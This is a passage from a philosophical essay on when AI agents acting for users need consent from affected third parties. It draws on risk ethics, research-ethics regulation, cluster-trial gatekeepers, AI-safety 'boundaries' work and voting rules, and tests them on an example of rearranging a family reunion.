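On the *ex ante* view, each person's objection is to the tiny risk she faces beforehand, so air travel is permissible. On the *ex post* view, the objection belongs to whoever will foreseeably lose an arm, and it isn't discounted for the low probability of injury. About ten people will be injured, and no passenger's benefit outweighs the loss of an arm, so air travel without compensation is wrong. Many philosophers consider this far too restrictive, although Sune Holm defends the *ex post* view as worth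 taking seriously in *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018).

Endörfer argues that the *ex ante* view has a problem too, because it could approve of paying Jeb a dollar in advance and nothing when he loses his arm, which Endörfer calls callous. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. At a one in a million risk, the promise of that compensation is worth 50 cents in advance to each person under the flight paths, so the *ex ante* view would rank paying everybody a dollar beforehand as better. Endörfer prefers the *ex post* view and argues that it would permit flying if injured people received enough compensation.

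Both versions avoid paralysis, at least where adequate compensation is possible, but neither requires anyone to ask Jeb. Contractualists consider the reasons that people in his position would generally have, so if he refuses for reasons of his own, his refusal has no special force. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, reaches a similar result from a theory of rights. In his theory, people have a right not to be exposed to risks without sufficient reason, and others have a right, within limits, to impose some risks as they go about their lives. Someone must then decide which reasons are sufficient. With an AI agent, that may be the user or the agent itself, and the best argument for the strict rule was that neither is a good judge.

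### Agents ask cheaply and act often

The literature on paralysis assumes that asking for consent takes a lot of time and effort. An AI agent can write to 200 people in seconds and keep track of their replies, which weakens Nozick's justification for acting first and compensating people later. If he is right that this is acceptable only where consent is impossible or very difficult to obtain, then agents should have to ask in cases where a busy person would not.

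But asking is easy only for the agent. If 200 agents each sent someone one request a day, and each request took ten seconds to answer, she would spend 33 minutes a day replying. Easy requests also don't resolve the case of Steel's pedestrian and neighbour, whose vetoes conflict however quickly they reply.

Agents also act more often than people. Suppose, with invented figures, that one action in 10,000 seriously harms a third party. A person who takes ten such actions a day has about a 31% chance of causing at least one serious harm in a year. An agent that takes 1,000 a day would cause about 36 a year. A threshold applied to single actions would miss this accumulated harm, and a user could stay below it by splitting a task into smaller steps.

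Nozick noted that many acts can be dangerous together even when each is too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause alarm. He thought banning them all would be unnecessarily strict, but that some central body would have to decide which to allow. He added that when different people perform the acts, no one person is responsible for the total risk. This could be easier to deal with for AI agents, since one company may run thousands of them and can limit how often they act.

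The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that everyday risks are justified because people would willingly let others impose normal risks on them in exchange for the right to do the same. Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a child who dies from such a risk has never had the benefit of this exchange. The same objection applies to people who do not use agents. They receive the messages, cancellations and mistakes of other people's agents and impose none in return, so they are in much the same position as Jeb.

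### The reunion

None of these theories gives most of the reunion's guests a veto. Moving the date inconveniences them, but keeping it inconveniences anyone who prefers the new one, and no principle could protect every guest from both. The choir has an even weaker case. If groups that might want a hall could veto other people's bookings, the choir would need permission from all of them before booking one, which would be worse for it than losing one Saturday.

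The nephew can compensate his aunt by repaying her deposit. But on Nozick's own condition, the agent should still ask her before it cancels the booking, because one message would reach her. She may also care more about the booking than the deposit.

The risk of the grandfather's journey depends on the harm in question. A crash would be improbable and would need an explanation, so the drive would be an ordinary risk under both a threshold and Smith's account. But a man with dementia may well be frightened when a stranger collects him at an unfamiliar hour, and his fear would need no explanation. If Smith's account extended to distress, the new driver would count as a high risk.

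No payment would make the cousin's illness private again, so compensation is of little use to her. She could reasonably reject a principle that let other people's software read about her health whenever it had access to a mailbox. Requiring her consent first would burden the man much less than that principle would burden her, since he could ask her privately whether the mailbox held anything she would rather the agent did not read.

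## The view that only some effects on third parties need consent

The limited consent rule requires consent only when an agent uses a person or enters what is hers to control. It tries to explain why the cousin has a strong claim to be asked before the agent reads about her illness, while the choir has no such claim over a Saturday it never booked.

Medical research already makes a similar distinction. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a workshop summary from the US Office for Human Research Protections, gives the example of studies in which scientists infect volunteers with gonorrhoea to test treatments. The volunteers must give informed consent. Their sexual partners could catch the disease too, but US regulations neither require researchers to ask the partners nor set a specific limit on the risk to them. Either the two groups differ in a way that justifies this, or the regulations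 treat the partners unfairly.

### Using people and putting them at risk

The legal philosopher Alec Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that research participants differ from bystanders. Researchers use participants as a means of conducting the study and of achieving whatever good would justify the risk, so they normally need consent before exposing participants to substantial danger. Because researchers do not use bystanders in this way, Walen concludes that consent is more often unnecessary for bystanders, even when they face similar danger.

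Suppose a man refuses to join a flu study, and the researchers secretly infect him anyway. His neighbour also objects to the study, because a volunteer lives across the landing and might pass the flu on to her. She and the man have the same chance of becoming seriously ill. The researchers need the man to be infected, since their results come from watching what the virus does to people like him. They don't need the neighbour, and the study would go on as before if she went abroad for a month. On Walen's argument, the man's refusal should have stopped the researchers from infecting him, but the neighbour's objection may not be enough to stop the study.

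The man's refusal is also easier to respect in practice, because researchers can find somebody else. They have to exclude the volunteer who lives near the neighbour to respect her refusal, and they may have to cancel the study if they cannot tell which neighbours are at risk. The philosopher Jonathan Herington pointed out at the OHRP workshop that cancelling can move the risk to other people, such as patients who would have benefited from the results.

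Walen's distinction fits some of the agent cases well. The Zurich researchers needed the Reddit posters' reactions, so they used the posters. The reunion agent does not use the choir, because the hall would be easier to book if the choir weren't there.

But people use one another all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food. Waiters and customers have at least agreed to deal with each other, but a tourist who follows a commuter to find the station exit uses him without any agreement, and she does not need his permission. An agent that reads a stranger's published review to choose a restaurant uses the reviewer just as harmlessly. The limited rule is more plausible if it covers only the use of something a person is entitled to withhold, such as her body, labour or private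 information. It then depends on an account of what people are entitled to withhold.

The distinction also leaves out some people with strong claims. When the agent cancels the aunt's booking, her loss doesn't benefit her nephew, who would be just as happy if she got her deposit back. In Walen's terms, she looks more like a bystander than a participant. But the agent should still ask her, because the decision to cancel is hers. Walen's argument therefore supports only the part of the limited rule about using people, and the part about entering what is theirs needs a separate defence.

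### Similar risks, similar protection

The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch asked the OHRP workshop to consider third parties whom researchers cannot or should not ask for consent. Researchers may be unable to identify them in advance, for example, or may have to reveal who is in the study in order to ask. She limited her argument to foreseeable physical harm.

She compared these third parties with research participants. US regulations set no upper limit on the risk to participants who consent, but a study that enrols people under a waiver of consent must pose no more than minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. She argued that the same limit should apply to third parties, because they have not consented either. She considered some exceptions that allow greater risk, including emergency trials and consent by a surrogate on a patient's behalf,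 but found them poor analogies for bystanders.

Seema Shah, another bioethicist at the workshop, saw no good moral distinction between third parties and participants who do not consent. She thought harm to third parties might be even more troubling, because people who don't know about a danger cannot take precautions. The problem is worse when the danger is unfamiliar. Someone who has never visited a country with Zika, a virus that can spread through sex, has no reason to suspect that her partner is carrying it. Asking for consent is partly a way to warn people.

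The Tuskegee study shows how badly research can harm people who were never enrolled in it. From 1975, the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the study, according to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), recommendations from a committee that advises the US health secretary. The researchers were studying only the men, but it is hard to believe that this weakened their families' complaint.

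Walen and Fernandez Lynch are partly answering different questions. He asks when researchers need consent, and she asks how much risk they may impose without it. The man in the flu study can complain both that the researchers used him and that they put him at risk. His neighbour can complain only about the risk, but his extra complaint does not weaken hers. A rule can therefore consistently require consent from him alone and still limit the risk to both of them. Walen and Fernandez Lynch do disagree about substantial risks to people who have not consented. Walen would sometimes allow researchers to impose such risks on bystanders, while Fernandez Lynch's comparison with participants would rule them out.

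Under the limited rule, most third parties affected by AI agents will have no veto. If Fernandez Lynch is right, they are still entitled to a limit on how much danger an agent may put them in.

### How much risk is acceptable without consent

The strictest limit dates from 2017, when the US National Institutes of Health consulted an expert panel about whether to fund a trial that would infect healthy volunteers with Zika to help develop a vaccine. Zika can cause severe neurological abnormalities in a fetus, and nobody was sure how long a volunteer could transmit it. The panel wrote, in a passage Steel quotes, that risks to third parties are "only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero". It reasoned that third parties generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent.

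In an account for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, panel members said a Zika trial might be justifiable in principle. They advised against one at the time because researchers already planned to test candidate vaccines in the field, which made the trial's value to society unclear. Fernandez Lynch served on the panel, but she later observed that the near-zero limit gives bystanders more protection than participants enrolled under a waiver. In 2020 she, Shah and others proposed a looser standard for trials that would infect volunteers with the coronavirus. Researchers would have to minimise the risks to third parties and keep them reasonable in relation to the trial's social value and below an upper limit.

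Minimal risk is a more familiar limit, but its meaning depends on whose daily life sets the baseline. *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children* rejects both healthy children and the children in the study as the standard, and proposes children whose daily lives do not unduly burden them. If the children in the study were the standard, researchers could expose a child to more danger because she already lived with more. EU law also uses a minimal-risk limit for some trials with people who cannot consent, and *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation* (Różyńska, 2025) examines what that limit should mean. With AI agents, the baseline could also move over time. If agents' mistakes became a normal part of life, a limit based on daily life would allow more of them.

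Fernandez Lynch took a third limit from tort law, which deals with harms that people do to one another without consent. Under the law of negligence, a person may impose a risk on others without asking or compensating them if she takes reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends on the value of her activity, the value of what it puts at risk, whether there was a safer way to do it, and whether the others could have avoided the harm. Herington added that some people are much less able than others to protect themselves.

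Suppose an agent could get a parcel delivered sooner by giving a courier company a colleague's home address. There is a small chance that the address will leak and somebody will use it to harm her.

| Limit | Source | May the agent share the address? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-zero risk | The Zika panel | Only if a harmful leak is all but impossible |
| Minimal risk | US rules on waivers of consent | Probably, since people give couriers their addresses every day, but it is unclear if she is hiding from a violent former partner |
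| Reasonable risk | The law of negligence | Not if the parcel could as easily go to her office |

Fernandez Lynch thought the choice between minimal and reasonable risk depended on whether research risks are special. Most agents do everyday tasks rather than research, so tort law's standard of reasonable risk seems to fit them better. It is also the hardest to turn into instructions for software because, as she acknowledged, reasonableness is a vague idea that courts define through precedent. Shah's point about unfamiliar dangers is another reason for caution, since people who have never dealt with an agent may not know how to protect themselves from one.

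None of these limits fully covers the colleague's complaint. She might object that the user should not have given out her address, even if it never leaked.

### The gap in US regulation

US research regulations protect "human subjects", and the rules for approving a study mention only risks to them. The regulations mention risks to other people in two other places. Institutions must report unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", and the review boards that approve studies must consider risks to fetuses and newborns. A board may therefore learn that a study has injured a participant's husband, even though it had no explicit duty to consider that risk beforehand.

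Members of the Zika panel had already complained about this gap. In *Contentious risks demand a new approach*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) wrote that existing regulation and ethics oversight deal poorly with risks to bystanders, and proposed a new mechanism for reviewing those risks in advance. In the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, Shah said that researchers running malaria trials had been very careful to stop infections from spreading, but she worried that other scientists might not think about bystanders at all because there was no accepted trigger for doing so.

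SACHRP recommended in March 2022 that review boards identify and try to minimise risks to these people. It called them "non-subjects", partly because "bystander" suggests somebody nearby, and research can harm people at a distance. Many boards already considered such risks, but critics worried that boards were taking on too many duties. The committee therefore proposed that boards review risks to non-subjects only when those risks are greater than minimal.

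The committee also suggested describing a risk by how probable, serious and foreseeable it is, and by how directly the harm follows from the research. If a volunteer in an infection study infects a relative at home, the harm is direct. If the relative then has a rare reaction to an unusual treatment, that harm comes from the treatment, not the study. The committee applied the same reasoning to an experimental operation that would prolong recovery for half the patients. The longer recovery would very probably burden those patients' families, but the committee left those burdens out because they depend on each family's circumstances.

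For AI agents, this test of directness would exclude from the consent requirement many remote effects that nobody could trace in advance. It could also excuse too much, because an agent's instruction may pass through a booking site, a payment service and another company's agent before anyone loses money, and a user could describe almost any loss as indirect.

The committee did not recommend that researchers get consent from everyone at more than minimal risk. Boards could arrange to inform people, or decide that this was unnecessary, impracticable or harmful to a participant. The committee was stricter about personal information. If a participant's partner becomes pregnant and researchers want identifiable information about the outcome, the board should at least require them to get her permission to contact her and to collect and use the data, even if she does not count as a research subject.

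Under the limited consent rule, boards similarly weigh most risks on people's behalf, but a woman decides for herself whether researchers may have information about her pregnancy. The committee did not apply this approach to all personal information. It accepted that passers-by might object to being recorded by wearable cameras, but it did not propose that researchers ask each of them for consent. It called for safeguards where the recording could damage their reputation, job or finances, or expose them to legal liability.

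SACHRP only gives advice, and Steel, writing in July 2026, still found no specific limits in US regulation on the risks that research may impose on non-participants.

### Boundaries in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers have suggested that AI systems should respect people's boundaries, which could supply the missing defence of the rule's second part. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects much of this work. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the story about the taboo on AGI, defines a boundary as an "approximate causal separation" between regions of a physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence round a family's yard and a digital firewall. He does not count every constraint or social norm as a boundary. He wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, so an AI system's reason for respecting a person's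 skin would not just be that she wants it to.

One way to make this precise uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system statistically from its surroundings. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. If *I* stands for the inside, *O* for the outside and *B* for the blanket, then

P(*I*, *O* | *B*) = P(*I* | *B*) × P(*O* | *B*).

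A person's blanket might consist of her perceptions and actions. Her thoughts and the outside world would then affect each other only through these. A device that altered her thoughts directly would break this separation.

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gave boundaries a role in his plan for safe advanced AI. The plan depends on finding a set of features of possible futures that humans can understand, such that keeping them all close to zero would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. He thinks boundary violations could be among these features. They would be much easier to specify than everything people value, but he accepts that they would leave out a lot of it. A system that respected boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because it develops inside the person's own boundary.

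Dalrymple aims to prevent disasters, and a lost deposit is not a disaster. The computer scientist Mark Miller's work on security applies more directly to everyday agents. In his approach, a program should have permission to read or change something only if it needs to. The compilation similarly divides a person's boundary into what only she can observe and what only she can control. Reading the cousin's message violates the first part, and cancelling the aunt's booking violates the second.

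This view has one clear advantage over a limit on risk, because users and agents are poor judges of what matters to other people. An agent can check whether it has permission to open a file without judging how much the owner would mind.

Readers of the compilation raised several objections in its comments. One was that a surgeon crosses a patient's boundary without doing anything wrong. A commenter replied that the patient has consented, but added that consent does not always cancel a violation. Another objection was that an AI system could run the whole economy until people could no longer run it themselves, then stop maintaining what keeps them alive. It would let them die without violating anyone's boundaries. A defender suggested that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That reply extends the idea of a boundary beyond physical ones,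 such as skin and fences, to agreements.

These problems are old ones about rights. Nozick also treated rights as boundaries, and a causal definition does not answer his questions about accidents and risks. A causal definition may also put the boundary in the wrong place. The aunt's booking is a record on the hall's computer, and nothing physically separates it from a nephew who has the confirmation number. The booking is hers because of a contract and the customs around it, which are closer to the social norms that Critch set aside. The cousin's message sits in a mailbox that her relatives are allowed to open, so the firewall surrounds all of them and does not keep them from reading it. Defining a boundary as a physical or technical separation therefore gives these two women too little protection. A boundary could instead be defined as whatever a person has the right to control, but someone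 would still have to specify what that includes.

### Sorting an agent's acts

Even without a complete theory of rights, one can still judge which of an agent's acts need consent. The table applies three approaches to five common acts. Walen and Fernandez Lynch were writing about research, so applying the approaches to agents goes beyond what they argued. In the last column, a person's boundary includes whatever they have a recognised right to control.

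| Act | Consent protects people from being used | Consent is necessary only above a limit on risk | Consent protects boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private information | Necessary if the task relies on that information | Depends on the harm that exposure could do | Necessary |
| Impersonating someone | Necessary, since the agent exploits her name | Depends on what the agent says | Necessary |
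| Spending or cancelling what is hers | Necessary if the task relies on her money or property; doubtful if her loss is a side effect | Depends on the size of the loss | Necessary |
| Sending an unsolicited message | Usually unnecessary | Usually unnecessary | Disputed |
| Competing for a scarce slot | Unnecessary | Usually unnecessary | Unnecessary |

The approaches agree most about competition. An agent that takes the last restaurant table uses nobody and enters nothing that belongs to the next caller. Competition can still be unfair. If agents checked a clinic's website every second and took each cancelled appointment, patients who phoned might never get one. But asking those patients for consent would be a strange remedy, because each would have a reason to refuse every other patient. The clinic could instead reserve some appointments for callers. Herington argued that research ethics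 should pay more attention to how harms and benefits are distributed across a population, and the patients' complaint is also about distribution.

The approaches differ more sharply over private information. David Lounsbury, a health researcher who spoke at the OHRP workshop, proposed that a participant's relative or friend counts as a research subject if a study collects private information about that person and the researcher can readily identify them. Under his test, researchers need that person's consent unless a waiver applies. One survey asked adult twins about their parents' mental health and physical characteristics, and parental objections led to a national debate about third parties in research. But most clinical studies take a family history, and Daniel Nelson, a former director of human research protection at the US Environmental Protection Agency, warned that researchers might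 be unable to run such studies if everyone in the family tree had to consent.

A related dispute concerns information that an agent reads but does not need. To find the date of a meeting, an agent may process every message in a mailbox, including one about a divorce. Walen's distinction gives little reason to object, because the agent does not use the information about the divorce, but the agent would cross a boundary that covers reading as soon as it opened the message. Miller's approach suggests that the user could avoid the problem by giving the agent a search tool that returns only messages about the meeting.

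Impersonation can affect both the person whose name the agent uses and the person who receives the message. If an agent writes to a landlord as one of his tenants, the tenant's consent removes the wrong to her but does not entitle the agent to deceive the landlord. An invented identity affects only the recipient. Nelson described students who wanted to pose as patients to find out whether pharmacists discriminated by race and appearance, and a professor who wrote to 200 restaurants falsely claiming that a diner had contracted severe food poisoning. The professor's letters could have led to restaurant staff losing their jobs. Asking the restaurants for consent would have spoiled the experiment, which is a reason to reject this sort of deception rather than to ignore the question of consent.

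It would be odd to require consent for a single honest, polite question, since people give out their addresses so that others can write to them, and they can ignore or delete what they don't want. The boundary view is harder to apply when an agent sends hundreds of messages, or writes one to exploit what it knows about the recipient's fears. Critch argues that an AI system should not interfere with people's perceptions or thoughts in ways that diminish their ability to decide whether to correct it. A manipulative message could violate a similar boundary even though it arrives in an inbox that anyone can write to, but there is no agreed point at which persuasion becomes interference.

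Spending and cancelling show most clearly why the limited rule cannot rely on risk alone. An agent that takes a pound from a stranger's account and invests it safely for her has probably done her no harm, but it still needed her permission. Most people would say the same about cancelling a booking, even one that the owner had forgotten. Herington suggested a narrower set of things that individuals might be able to veto: risks to bodily autonomy, matters of personal conscience, and anything that undermines equal citizenship. That list might suit medical research, but it would leave people's accounts and calendars open to other people's agents.

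### The reunion, act by act

Under the limited rule, the agent may book the new Saturday without consulting the choir. It may also write to the 40 guests, who can reasonably expect to hear from the man about a reunion. If the message reads as though he wrote it himself, it misleads the guests without their consent, even though he has agreed to the use of his name. The agent could avoid this by stating in the message that it is an AI organising the change for him.

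Whether the agent needs the cousin's consent depends on how it searches. If it reads the whole mailbox, it learns about her illness and, under the boundary approach, needs her consent even if it never mentions the illness. Walen's distinction protects her less, because the agent has no use for the information. Under a minimal-risk limit, the answer would depend on whether the agent stored the message and who might see it later. The man can avoid most of this problem by restricting the search to messages about the hall and the date, although the cousin might have mentioned her illness in one of those.

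The grandfather's journey is harder to classify. The agent gains nothing from his distress, so it does not use him. But it does more than alter his circumstances, since it decides when he leaves home and who drives him. Another guest who disliked the new driver could refuse to get into the car, but the grandfather may be less able to, and his fear would be a foreseeable and direct result of the change. If people have a right to control anything, they have a right to control where others take them, so the limited rule should require his consent or the permission of someone entitled to speak for him.

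Cancelling the aunt's booking most clearly requires her consent, although neither Walen's distinction nor a causal boundary explains why. If the agent cancelled, the hall would think she had done it herself, so the agent would be impersonating her as well as giving up her booking. Her nephew could avoid both problems by having the agent reserve the new date and leaving her to decide whether to cancel the old one.

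## The view that a community can give permission for its members

Under the limited consent rule, the choir cannot veto the family's Saturday booking. Somebody still has to set the policy that the hall goes to whoever books first, and that policy affects the choir more than any single booking does. Defenders of collective permission think the people who live under such a policy should decide it together, through their law, their representatives or a vote.

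Letting a community give permission for its members avoids the conflict of vetoes. Steel's pedestrian and downstairs neighbour cannot each forbid whatever endangers them, but Steel finds it sensible for their community to decide how people may drive and how sturdy floors must be. A town sets one speed limit, so individual refusals cannot conflict. This also takes the decision away from the driver, who is a poor judge of how his speed affects other people.

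The drawback is that a member who votes against the decision is still subject to it. She has not consented, and saying that she did so through her community would be misleading. Defenders therefore have to explain what gives the group authority over her and how far that authority extends. Medical researchers face the same questions when they test a treatment on a whole village or hospital ward.

### Trials on whole villages and wards

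In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups to a treatment by chance, rather than individual patients as in most clinical trials. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* (McRae, Weijer and colleagues, 2011) discusses a trial of a new insecticide against malaria in rural Pakistan. The researchers divided 180 square kilometres into nine sectors of about 2,000 people each. In some sectors, teams sprayed all living quarters, storerooms and animal sheds with one of two preparations of the insecticide. The other sectors received none. Spraying cut the yearly rate of one type of malaria by 95% and of another by 80%.

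Village elders gave permission for the trial. A villager who objected could have kept the sprayers out of her own home, but she could not have avoided every other treated building, and the insecticide had a half-life of about six months. McRae and colleagues conclude that refusing would have been meaningless.

They argue that an ethics committee could have waived consent for the spraying, because asking everyone was not feasible and the risk was minimal. Spraying was already the main way of preventing malaria in Pakistan, and the World Health Organization recommended this insecticide. They do not rely on the elders to justify the spraying. In their view, a person who consents to research adopts its aims as her own, which partly justifies putting her at risk for other people's benefit. It is hard to see how an elder could adopt those aims for her. They think the trial would have been unethical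 if the risk had been more than minimal, whatever the elders said.

The waiver would not have covered the whole study. The researchers also took blood from people with fevers and from 200 to 300 schoolchildren in each sector. They could have asked for consent to each sample, so McRae and colleagues say they should have, even though a blood test is a minor procedure.

Hospitals raise similar problems. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of night staffing in an intensive care unit. The researchers randomly assigned the unit, for seven nights at a time, to have either trainee doctors alone or trainees and a specialist in the building. Patients could not choose their own staffing because it was the same for everyone in the unit, but the researchers could still tell them about the trial.

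An agent that draws up a ward's staff rota would affect patients in the same way. Patients could not opt out of the rota, but the hospital could keep the agent out of a patient's records until she agreed. If people cannot refuse one part of a task, that is no reason to stop asking for their consent to the rest.

### What gatekeepers may authorise

Researchers often turn to gatekeepers, meaning people or bodies that speak for a group or control access to it. Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, randomly sampled 300 published cluster trials. Only 69 of the reports clearly identified a gatekeeper, but 95% of the 181 authors who answered a later survey said their trial had one. The gatekeepers included community leaders, sports coaches, head teachers and workplace managers. In a Canadian trial of a school exercise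 programme, teachers accepted the programme on behalf of their pupils, whether or not the parents had agreed to let researchers evaluate their children.

Gallo and colleagues reject this kind of proxy consent for competent adults because it would violate their autonomy. A proxy normally decides for someone who lacks the capacity to decide, and is usually a relative who knows her values. Most members of a cluster can decide for themselves, have never authorised the gatekeeper to do it for them, and may hardly know him.

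Gatekeepers do have other powers. The table sets out the main ones, with comparable decisions about AI agents.

| Decision in a trial | May the gatekeeper make it? | Comparable decision about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for a competent member | No, unless she has authorised it | A manager lets an agent read an employee's private messages |
| Enrol the group | Yes, if he has legitimate authority over this matter | A tenants' association lets an agent manage the shared laundry |
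| Give access to an organisation | Yes, after considering staff, costs and policy | A company connects an agent to its systems |
| Let researchers approach someone | Yes, if he has a duty of care towards her, as a doctor or teacher does | A doctor lets an agent contact her patients |

Permission to enrol the group is required in addition to individual consent. If a village council refuses, the researchers have to stay away. If it agrees, they may start asking the villagers, but each villager can still refuse, and the council cannot give up that right for them.

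The council also needs legitimate authority. *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) requires that the gatekeeper's role cover the decision and that the members recognise the gatekeeper's authority to make it. Many groups have nobody who meets both conditions. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* points out that trials often randomise households, classrooms or hospital wards, which are not communities in the usual sense. Groups can also contain smaller groups. A school board may approve something that harms one of its schools, and Weijer and colleagues warn that a gatekeeper at the top may be unable to consider everyone's interests.

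A trial of longer kidney dialysis shows that permission from leaders can do little to secure patients' cooperation. The trial needed the agreement of two companies that own dialysis units, so their executives effectively acted as gatekeepers, according to *Ethical and regulatory issues of pragmatic cluster randomized trials*. Units in one arm were supposed to give new patients sessions of at least four and a quarter hours. Largent and colleagues report that the trial stopped early because too few sessions followed the plan. The trial team thought this was mainly because patients did not want longer sessions than others at the same unit, and later said that consulting patients more beforehand might have led to a better design.

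Consultation is weaker than permission because researchers should consider the advice but need not follow it, including in the emergency trials for which US rules require consultation. But it can reveal objections that executives would miss. An employer who switches on an agent for a whole department is in much the same position as the dialysis companies. He can decide that the agent is worth the money and complies with company policy, but he cannot consent for a colleague whose working relationships it will analyse, and he may not know what she would object to.

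The moderators of r/changemyview asked the University of Zurich to require their permission for future research, which would let them block it. They have a reasonable claim to that power, at least if the forum's users accept their authority over its rules. But their permission would not have allowed researchers to experiment on a poster who had not agreed.

### Whether obeying the law is enough

Some bioethicists want communities to authorise research directly. David Buchanan, whom Steel quotes, argues that just as researchers may not treat individuals merely as means, communities should have a collective right to decide whether to take part. Carolyn Neuhaus defends such a requirement for field trials that release genetically modified animals. She argues that it respects the people affected by giving them control over their gardens, pets and playgrounds.

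Steel agrees that communities have this right, but he thinks democracies already give them a way to exercise it. People can organise and lobby over medical research as they do over other issues. Their governments turn the results into law, and the officials who enforce it ultimately answer to voters. He concludes that researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission, and need to approach the community directly only if a legislature requires it.

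One objection is that democracies represent some groups badly. Steel replies that only serious failures of representation count, because every real state represents some groups badly. If any such failure cancelled a state's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over taxes, food safety and traffic, and no government could legitimately regulate anything.

It is also unclear which community researchers would ask. Steel discusses a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. Each participant consented, but the trial could also affect other gay men by changing how common the infections were or by promoting resistance in bacteria. That seems a good reason to ask gay men as a group, and an equally good reason to ask everyone in France who is sexually active, since resistant bacteria would affect them too. The argument sets no clear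 limit on who should be asked. Steel settles on democratic states because they involve the widest range of people through procedures that most of us accept as legitimate.

The argument works well against giving one small group exclusive control, but it also makes the choice of the state look arbitrary, because resistant bacteria spread across the French border. Steel has to defend that choice on the practical ground that no wider body has a comparable claim to speak for the people concerned.

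He makes an exception for states that clearly cannot speak for some of the people they govern, such as an authoritarian state in violent conflict with a minority. He compares a community in this position to a patient who lacks capacity and has nobody to represent her. Doctors should wait if she will recover in a few hours and the decision depends heavily on her values, but they stabilise her if she arrives unconscious after a car crash. Similarly, researchers may have to create a process through which the community can decide, or they may be justified in going ahead without one.

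Steel's example of research that could go ahead is a study of cheap reflective roof coatings that keep homes cooler. Hardly anyone favours dangerously hot homes, and delay would probably mean more illness and death. Research on empowering a stigmatised group is different, because researchers may not know what a fair political process would decide. Steel thinks this uncertainty counts strongly against proceeding.

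The same test could apply to agents. An agent that sends flood warnings to people under an authoritarian government resembles the roofing study, but one that compiles a list of activists' relatives from public posts does not, even if local law allows it.

### A vote that protects minorities

Steel leaves open how a community should reach its decisions. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study this mathematically. In their model, each person ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. A rule then determines which options have society's consent, and somebody chooses among those later. They give three reasons for excluding an option:

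- too few people accept it;
- it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority;
- a clearly better option is available.

The first reason leads to a support threshold, such as half the voters. In the simplest case of the third reason, if everyone accepts at least one option, any option that somebody rejects is excluded.

The second reason calls for a group veto. A group of *s* people out of *n* can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and the share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*.

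Suppose there are 100 people and 10 options, and 30 of the people rank the options in the same order and find the last two unacceptable. For a group of 30, the share must be greater than 1 − 30/100, or 0.7.

| Place in the group's ranking | Share of options the group prefers | Can the group block it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10th (worst) | 9/10 = 0.9 | Yes |
| 9th | 8/10 = 0.8 | Yes |
| 8th | 7/10 = 0.7 | No, because 0.7 is not greater than 0.7 |

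The other 70 people cannot get the last two options passed, even if they all approve of them. Under a simple majority threshold, both would have passed. The 30 could not block their eighth choice even if they found it unacceptable, but with one more member who shared their views, the required share would fall to 0.69 and they could block it.

In general, if *s* people out of *n* rank *m* options the same way, they can block their worst *k* options when *k*/*m* is less than *s*/*n* and they find all *k* unacceptable. If the 40 reunion guests were choosing among ten Saturdays, 12 parents with the same school calendar could rule out their two worst dates. One guest alone could not rule out any, because that would require more than 40 dates to choose from.

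The veto depends on the number of options, which is a weakness if an agent draws up the list. Suppose 11 out of 100 people object to one of ten options. They can block it. If the agent adds ten slight variations on that option, the group objects to 11 of the 20 options but can block only two. The agent could defeat the veto this way without intending to.

Dong and colleagues also found that the veto alone can let through options that almost nobody accepts, because the people who dislike them prefer different alternatives. They therefore propose a version in which a group's blocking power grows as fewer people accept the option. This guarantees that at least half the voters support every option that passes. If 30 people object and 70 accept, the objectors' blocking power rises from 30/100 to 30/70, enough to block up to four options out of ten.

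They tested the rules on five datasets. The table's last column shows how often a majority threshold allowed an option that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto.

| Dataset | What people judged | Cases | Majority threshold failed a minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | Four AI answers to an ethical prompt | 319 | 50 |
| Synthetic | Five options, with computer-generated voters | 600 | 115 |
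| Political | Candidates in real elections | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney exchange | Who should have priority for a kidney | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | Policies for driverless cars in moral dilemmas | 60 | 0 |

The basic veto had the opposite fault, admitting an option with less than half the voters' support in 52 of the CoVal cases and in every political, kidney and Moral Machine case. The combined rule avoided both faults in every case, as was already mathematically guaranteed. The data show that the simpler rules often fail on realistic preferences, although in two of the five datasets a majority threshold did minorities no harm of this kind.

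It is less clear from the results whether such a vote amounts to consent. Dong and colleagues assume that people vote truthfully, but a group could exaggerate its objections to get its favourite option. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, they calculated which options participants found acceptable from preferences expressed in other ways. They also say that readers may substitute "approval" for "consent" without misunderstanding the paper. But a guest can approve of a date and still have the right to complain if somebody cancels her hotel room to arrange it.

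### Driverless cars

Waymo operates driverless taxis in California under a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which is part of an elected government. Nobody asks pedestrians individually whether they will share the road with these cars, but on Steel's argument, the community has given permission on their behalf.

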